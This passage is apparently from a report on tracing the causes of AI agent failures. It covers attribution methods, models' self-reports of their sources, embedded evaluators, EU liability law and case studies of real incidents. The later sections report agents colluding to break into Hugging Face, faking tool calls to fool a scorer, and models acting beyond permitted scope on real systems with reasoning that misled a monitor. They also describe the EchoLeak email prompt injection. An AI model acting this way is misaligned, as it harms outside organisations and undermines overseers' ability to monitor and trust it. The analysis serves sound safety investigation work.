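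The system may also have changed by the time an auditor queries it. The cache entry may have expired, or the shop may have rebuilt its document index. If the agent leaks in 1% of emails, the auditor needs about 300 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. If none appears, the auditor can't tell whether the fault is rare or the shop has repaired it.

A's own questions can also spoil the evidence. If A quotes the number in a reply, the number enters A's conversation and perhaps the agent's memory notes, and the agent may repeat it later. A test should use a new account and never mention the number.

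### Excluding the five candidate sources

The email alone doesn't rule out any of the five sources. A can get facts about B by ringing the number, which is more useful than asking the agent further questions. In the EU, B can also ask the shop for a copy of the personal data it holds about B, which should show whether B has any old tickets or orders. The shop normally has a month to reply.

| Candidate source | What would exclude it | Remaining doubt |
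|---|---|---|
| Memorised ticket | B got the number after the shop last fine-tuned the model | The shop may not disclose that date |
| Retrieved ticket | B has never given the shop the number in a ticket | Someone else's ticket may contain it |
| Wrong record | B has never placed an order | B's number may be on another person's order |
| Session cache | B had not used the shop for weeks before the leak | Outsiders don't know how long entries last |
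| Planted instruction | Archived help pages from that day contain no such line | The shop's index may hold a different version |

If B is an ordinary customer with an old ticket, a recent order and a visit that morning, A can rule out at most the planted instruction.

An auditor can learn a little more from a canary test with two accounts. The first account puts one invented number in an order and a different one in a support ticket. If the second account receives the ticket number within the hour, the model's weights are not the source, because the shop has had no time to fine-tune on it. If the second account receives the order number, neither kind of ticket is responsible, but the lookup tool, the cache and a planted instruction all remain possible. Either result applies only to the system as it is today. The text-only membership tests described earlier are too unreliable to show whether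 a single number was in the training data.

### Attribution through a substitute model

Training-data attribution usually requires the model's gradients. An investigator who doesn't have them can train a substitute model on the same data and compute the attribution scores on that. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an image classifier, a music generator and the language model GPT-2.

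They retrained each target model on 50 random subsets of its training data. For each test example, they added up the attribution scores of the training examples in each subset and checked how closely the ranking of these totals matched the ranking of the 50 retrained models' outputs. A score of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Target | Substitute | Score |
|---|---|---|
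| Image classifier (ResNet-9) | Same design and size | 0.32 |
| Image classifier | Same design, a quarter of the size | 0.28 |
| Image classifier | ResNet-18, a related but different design | 0.10 |
| Image classifier | Plain three-layer network | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Same design and size | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2, two-thirds of the size | 0.16 |
| GPT-2 | Same kind of design, 3% of the size | 0.10 |

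A similar design mattered more than a similar size. Training the substitute to imitate the target's outputs, which an outsider who can query the target could do, raised ResNet-18's score only from 0.099 to 0.105. The substitutes' outputs became more like the target's, so similar behaviour doesn't guarantee similar gradients. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current methods still fail when only a model's outputs are available.

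The evidence on mismatched designs comes from the image classifier, since every substitute for GPT-2 was a GPT-2 variant. Even the best of these variants scored only 0.17, so it was a weak guide to which tickets mattered.

The method also requires the training data, so Customer A, which has no tickets to score, cannot use it. It suits a shop that has its own tickets but rents a model whose design the vendor has disclosed. Such a shop might not need to train the substitute, because GPT-2 scored 0.18 before fine-tuning on the data and 0.16 afterwards.

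### Context attribution from text alone

Most context attribution methods need token probabilities. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, describe a method called ESCI that learns from a model's replies alone:

1. Collect replies from the target model, using about 20,000 queries.
2. Train a small network to distinguish real pairs of prompts and replies from mismatched ones, including pairs of fragments.
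3. Train a second network to select the prompt sentences that best match a chosen sentence of the reply, while selecting as few as possible.

The second network then needs no further queries. LIME, a standard alternative, deletes random sets of sentences and compares the new replies. It took 1,000 queries per prompt in this setting, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts.

In the main test, models wrote short biographies from lists of facts. Rezaee and colleagues had each model write again, first from only the selected sentences and then from everything except those sentences. Another model judged how well each new text supported the original sentence. The table shows the difference between the two results, which should be large and positive.

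| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Word matching | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| ESCI | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Asking the target model itself | 0.07 | 0.29 |

On this measure, ESCI did better than the models' own explanations only for Llama, although Rezaee and colleagues make the claim more generally. On a second measure, sentence similarity, word matching scored about 0.24 for both models and ESCI scored 0.02. A plain search of the prompt works better for tracing a copied phone number.

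ESCI also needs the full text of the prompt, but A has only A's own message. That message never contained B's number, so ESCI would be applied to the wrong sentences. In this work only the model is a black box, while for A the whole pipeline is.

### Asking the model where its answer came from

The easiest evidence to get is the agent's own answer to "Where did you get that number?" In experiments by Afendulev and colleagues, a model read a one-sentence document, answered a factual question, and then reported whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. One document contained the false claim that the capital of France is Tokyo, and the model answered "Tokyo".

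In four models, removing or replacing the document after the model answered, but before it was asked about the answer's source, changed none of the reports. The models could still quote the replacement, so they weren't ignoring it. Every report reversed, as the previous section described, after a transplant of the internal state that the model had stored while processing the question and answer.

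In the two smaller models, shifting that stored state in a learned direction reversed 98.9% to 100% of the reports, while random shifts of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. Applying the learned shift while the model was still answering changed which source it actually used in 51% to 85% of cases. The reports therefore depend on something that happened during the answer, which is a reason not to dismiss them as pure invention.

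The experiments don't show how often such reports are right, because Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs where the original report matched the expected source. They also asked about the source in the same conversation, with the stored state intact. A will probably ask in a new session, where the model builds a new state from whatever text the code supplies. If that text includes the email but not the retrieved ticket, its report of the source will be a guess.

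Models also do poorly when they report their sources within the same reply. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) checked these reports against re-runs. The researchers gave a model a question along with a user's suggested answer, then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. The suggestion counted as influential if the model had adopted it and gave that answer in at most one re-run, and as not influential if the model hadn't adopted it or gave the same answer in at least three.

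*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model credits and the share of other suggestions that it correctly leaves out. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50, which is what guessing would score, and 0.66. Nine of them credited at most 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

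### Training models to report what a re-run would show

Zhou and colleagues then used a method called CREDIT to train models to report their sources more accurately. The model ends each answer with a line naming what it relied on. CREDIT replaces that line with the result of the re-runs, either the influential source or "none", and fine-tunes the model on the corrected answers.

Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters scored between 0.49 and 0.80 before training and between 0.85 and 0.90 after. On the larger question set that Zhou and colleagues used for the frontier models, the three main models reached 0.79 to 0.81. Training with shuffled labels left the score at 0.50, so the improvement came from the re-run results, not from practice with the format.

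However, part of the task is easy. A rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scores 0.76 to 0.89, and a user can apply it without help from the model. When the answer matched the suggestion, the trained models scored 0.69 to 0.82.

The skill transferred unevenly to other sources. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Source of the information | Included in training | Before | After |
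|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | Yes | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | Yes | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | Yes | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Data attached to the question | No | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| User's claimed expertise | No | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt | No | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The gain for data attached to the question shrank from 0.24 to 0.04 when the wording changed. Training on user suggestions alone lowered the score for tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model learned to credit only users. The three main models scored 0.75 to 0.79 when the prompt contained two conflicting sources.

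In 32 of 50 omissions that Zhou and colleagues examined, the model presented an influenced answer as its own knowledge. That mistake would be serious for the shop because it would wrongly point to a memorised ticket. If 90% of leaked numbers come from the context, and the model makes each kind of error 14% of the time, as Qwen3-8B did with user suggestions, then 59% of its "none" reports about leaked numbers will be wrong.

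Even a correct "none" could mislead, because if two passages both contain B's number, CREDIT's re-runs, like leave-one-out, credit neither of them. Zhou and colleagues advise using these statements only to supplement re-runs. An outsider also can't add the training, which requires control of the model.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some outsiders can establish more because a company gives them access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses problems that arise during training or internal use, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as well as the model. Apollo does this kind of work and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument fits the shop's case, where an outsider who tests the agent today can't see what the cache held yesterday.

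In October 2026 Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Under earlier, stricter terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) using only an internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part, but did neither.

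The new terms still leave readers with little evidence to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and publish any disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

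OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each has an agreed scope:

- Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert attempts to align or control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work.
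- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the arrangement but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access promised by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no common standard defines what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

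None of these arrangements would help A much, because the evaluators work at the companies that develop models, while the shop holds the tickets, order records, cache and logs.

### Disclosure through the courts

A court can order a company to disclose evidence it would not volunteer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. As of early December 2026, nobody can rely on it yet, and agents already in use generally stay under the older rules.

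The claimant first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and with protection for trade secrets. The shop could have to disclose the trace of A's run, if it kept one.

The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. However, the court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions.

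A claimant could therefore win without identifying which of the five sources leaked the number. The source would still matter to the model's vendor, which is liable as a component maker only if a defect in its component made the product defective.

The directive would not compensate B for a loss of privacy alone. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data. B could use it if, for example, the leak led to harassment that caused a diagnosed illness. For the exposure of the number alone, B would have to claim under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. B would then need to prove an infringement and the damage it caused, but not which part of the pipeline was at fault.

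## How the causes of real incidents were found

Most of the studies so far tested their methods on failures that researchers had planted or collected for a benchmark. After a real incident, investigators have to work with whatever records survive, and they have no known correct answer to check their conclusion against.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposed a framework for finding the causes of incidents, based on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. In this framework, an incident is the end of a chain that can include three kinds of cause.

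| Kind of cause | What it covers | Example from the shop | Useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factor | Training data, training methods, system prompt, orchestration code | The memorised ticket or the session cache | Logs of each component, change logs |
| Contextual factor | The task, the tools and the information the agent receives | The wrong record, the retrieved ticket or the planted instruction | Prompts, retrieved text, tool versions and errors |
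| Cognitive error | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act | The model overlooks another customer's name on the record | The model's reasoning text and actions |

"Cognitive" errors here are visible flaws in behaviour, and the term doesn't imply human-like thought. They come last in the chain and result from the other two kinds of cause, so an investigator who stops at "the model overlooked the name" has described the step closest to the harm but not its origin.

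Ezell and colleagues advise developers to store the complete inputs and outputs of every component for an initial period, and to keep them longer if an incident needs more investigation. Re-running an incident also requires the exact model version and its settings. At the time, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and had agreements with some customers to store nothing. Investigators use the framework to form hypotheses about the cause, which they then have to test.

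### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine, and the agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

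METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the benchmark's answers. They already had a way to generate the answers, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not implemented that check.

METR identified several contributing causes outside the model. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and these tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough budget to run for days, and they could find one another through a shared software store. The model also contributed. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they expected it to help the group cheat and were inclined to help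 their peers. One researcher suggested that training to cooperate with other agents could explain why the agents accepted assignments from one another, but the investigation did not cover this.

An earlier event supports this account. On July 4, the agents' heavy use of the store caused an outage, and OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access. It installed a fresh copy of the store on July 6, which erased all the agents' messages, and restarted the experiments the next day. By the evening of July 8, agents were exchanging messages again. This accidental re-run with one thing changed suggests that the old messages were not necessary for the behaviour.

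METR worked mainly from logs. These were about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the break-in. METR substantially revised its report after receiving a broader set. It traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them, and from this estimated that the final set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. Some transcripts ended early, and system resets had erased parts of others.

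The agents had also faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts to test whether they could deceive the scorer. METR found only small, obvious fakes but couldn't rule out subtler ones. Any method that relies on logs has this problem if the agent under investigation can alter them.

The text was far too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model overlooked a large amount of data for one figure and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model, and METR couldn't rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

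The largest gap is that METR could not re-run the model behind the other 95%, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR therefore couldn't test whether the same agents would have attacked Hugging Face if their tasks had been solvable. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and that this could take weeks or months.

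### Anthropic's revised diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure of the attack led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three of its models entered the systems of real organisations. Each model's exercise involved breaking into a simulated network. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment, which belonged to an outside company, Irregular, had left the internet accessible.

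The first diagnosis, in July, relied heavily on the models' reasoning text. That text mostly described the systems the models entered as parts of the exercise, so Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own goals or judgement).

In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements. It still blamed the misconfiguration but now also named two faults in the models. One was *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was *recklessness*, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm.

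The most worrying incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that outside organisations' systems installed. Investigators showed each tool output from that run, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions.

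The investigators also restored transcripts at chosen points, edited the context and let the models continue. This is a form of the replay described earlier.

| Model | Change to the context | Result with the change | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the network is real | Says the target may be real in 88% of re-runs | About 11% |
| Mythos 5 | The same hints | Acts outside the test environment in about 45% | About 45% |
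| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the permitted targets, just before it acts | Stops in 90% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stops in 40% | 0% |
| Internal research model | A fictitious company's name in place of the real one | Stops in 0% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company has existed for years | Acts against the company in about 67% | About 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access is not permitted | Acts against the company in about 23% | About 69% |

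The hints changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not how often it acted, so a sincere belief that it was in a simulation can't fully explain its behaviour. Telling it outright that it had reached the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by the original route, although in 22% of those re-runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was real, and its actions depended more on whether it seemed to have permission.

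In July, Anthropic had noted that its newest model, the internal research model, stopped after recognising a real company. When investigators restarted the model from the same point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the re-runs. It might have stopped later in the others, but the July observation came from a single run and may have been luck.

Anthropic most trusts reasoning text and the models' answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience with them. It has less confidence in the re-runs and in its tools for reading a model's internal state, which only weakly suggested that Mythos 5 had unstated doubts. The re-runs seem to deserve more weight when the question is about causes, because reasoning text had supported the July diagnosis and the follow-up answers changed with the wording. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an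 ordinary question, but in 27% when the question was presented as private.

The re-runs have weaknesses too. In the longer ones, another Claude model made up the tool results, and each started from a transcript that might already contain harmful behaviour. Language models also graded most of the results.

Reasoning text can mislead an automatic judge as well. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When investigators removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50% of them.

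Anthropic did not find a single cause in training. Mildly biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2–4% of the training episodes it examined and did not become more common as training went on. A comparison between the released Mythos 5 and another version that had branched off from it partway through training was more informative. The other version had done more exercises on respecting boundaries, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. It averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The test used simulated scenarios, so it shows that training can affect the tendency, but not that having fewer of these exercises caused this incident.

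The incidents went undiscovered for months. Anthropic found the first three on July 24, a day after it began looking, and the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations it had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. If records had been kept for only 30 days, those from January and April would have been gone before anyone looked. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

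Anthropic carried out this assessment of its own models. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently.

### Unintended actions on live websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes less serious cases, some of them on websites run by US government agencies. It groups them by what Claude did:

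- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form that it should not have submitted
- getting around a restriction on access to data
- getting around the limits of its own web tool

These categories describe symptoms, and each could have several causes. A model may get around a restriction because its training rewarded persistence, because its instructions didn't say the restriction was deliberate, or because it couldn't complete the task any other way. The action could look the same in all three cases.

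Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It doesn't name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to, and it withholds some details of each case. This protects the affected websites but makes it harder for outsiders to check an explanation.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Like the shop's filter for phone numbers, this fix works whatever the cause, so its success won't show why the model acted as it did.

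### The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a user's work email and documents. In 2025, outside researchers at the security group Aim Labs showed that a malicious email with hidden instructions could make it pass private data to an attacker without any action by the user. *EchoLeak* (2025) dates the discovery to January and the public advisory to June. Microsoft knew of no attack on its customers that used the flaw, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), so investigators had no real leak to reconstruct.

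The researchers wrote the malicious email themselves, so they knew where the attack began, just as the makers of a benchmark know which error they inserted. They also established that several of Microsoft's defences had failed together.

Ezell and colleagues used the Copilot flaw as a test case for their framework. From public information, they could tell that the orchestration code had blocked neither the hidden instructions nor the outgoing data. They couldn't tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. A mistake would call for a better way of marking untrusted text, while knowing compliance would suggest further training.

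To answer this, investigators would need Copilot's activity logs, the model's reasoning text, and the documentation and change logs for its defences. Outsiders also can't re-run the vulnerable version, because Microsoft hosts the service and has fixed the flaw.

### Separating the configuration from the model

The reports on Hugging Face, Anthropic's September incidents and EchoLeak all describe both a fault in the model and a fault in the system around it. To show that both faults were necessary for the harm, investigators would have to fix each one separately and see whether the harm stopped.

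The reason to fault the configuration for the September incidents is that a model without internet access can't enter real systems over the internet. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

The model's contribution is harder to isolate. Anthropic ran several models through simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. A difference this large in the same type of exercise is good evidence that the model matters. The percentages are less reliable, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also acted harmfully only when they considered some part of the situation fake, and in these tests they were right.

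In another test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The behaviour can therefore occur without an accidental connection, although both sets of tests ran without the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards.

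The two causes have not yet been fully separated. Anthropic's prompts falsely told the models that they had no internet access. This was a configuration error, but it could cause harm only through how the models interpreted their surroundings. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that a truthful prompt might have changed the models' behaviour. The September re-runs used transcripts edited partway through, after the models had read the false statement. A cleaner test would repeat the whole exercise on a simulated internet, with a truthful prompt in half the runs.

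Models' behaviour also depended on whether they could give up. When investigators gave the internal research model a permitted way to end an impossible task, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target. In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task, but a second configuration error stopped it. It tried seven more times during the run. Behaviour that looks like a fixed disposition can therefore depend on the options available to the model.

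The Hugging Face logs contain evidence for both kinds of cause, but telling them apart would require re-runs. In EchoLeak, outside researchers could change the email but could not replace the model while leaving Copilot's defences unchanged.

### What a case report can establish

A well-documented case proves that a particular combination of causes can occur. For example, developers can no longer assume that a model will stop when it reaches a real company's systems, because some models have continued.

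Case reports are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, but that ratio is a poor guide to the models' behavior because many of those runs may never have combined an open connection with a task the model couldn't complete. In METR's investigation, more than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. Yet the roughly 1,200 agents that ever used the board were a small minority of those OpenAI had launched. Neither proportion is the rate at which agents with impossible tasks attack other systems.

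A single case also doesn't show what would have happened under different conditions. Anthropic's September assessment came closest to using formal research methods to find out. It compared edited re-runs with unchanged ones and tested two versions of a model with different training. To look for causes in the training data, it classified whole episodes by behaviour but did not estimate the influence of individual examples. METR relied on reading logs, and a language model did most of the reading. Benchmark results give little reason to trust that method, since judges usually missed the faulty step even in the much shorter runs of *LongRCA Bench*.

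If the shop published a report on its leak, readers might learn that a shared cache and a model that overlooks names can together expose a phone number. To measure how often such a mix-up exposes a number, the shop would have to find every run where the cache mixed up two customers, including those that ended with a harmless email.
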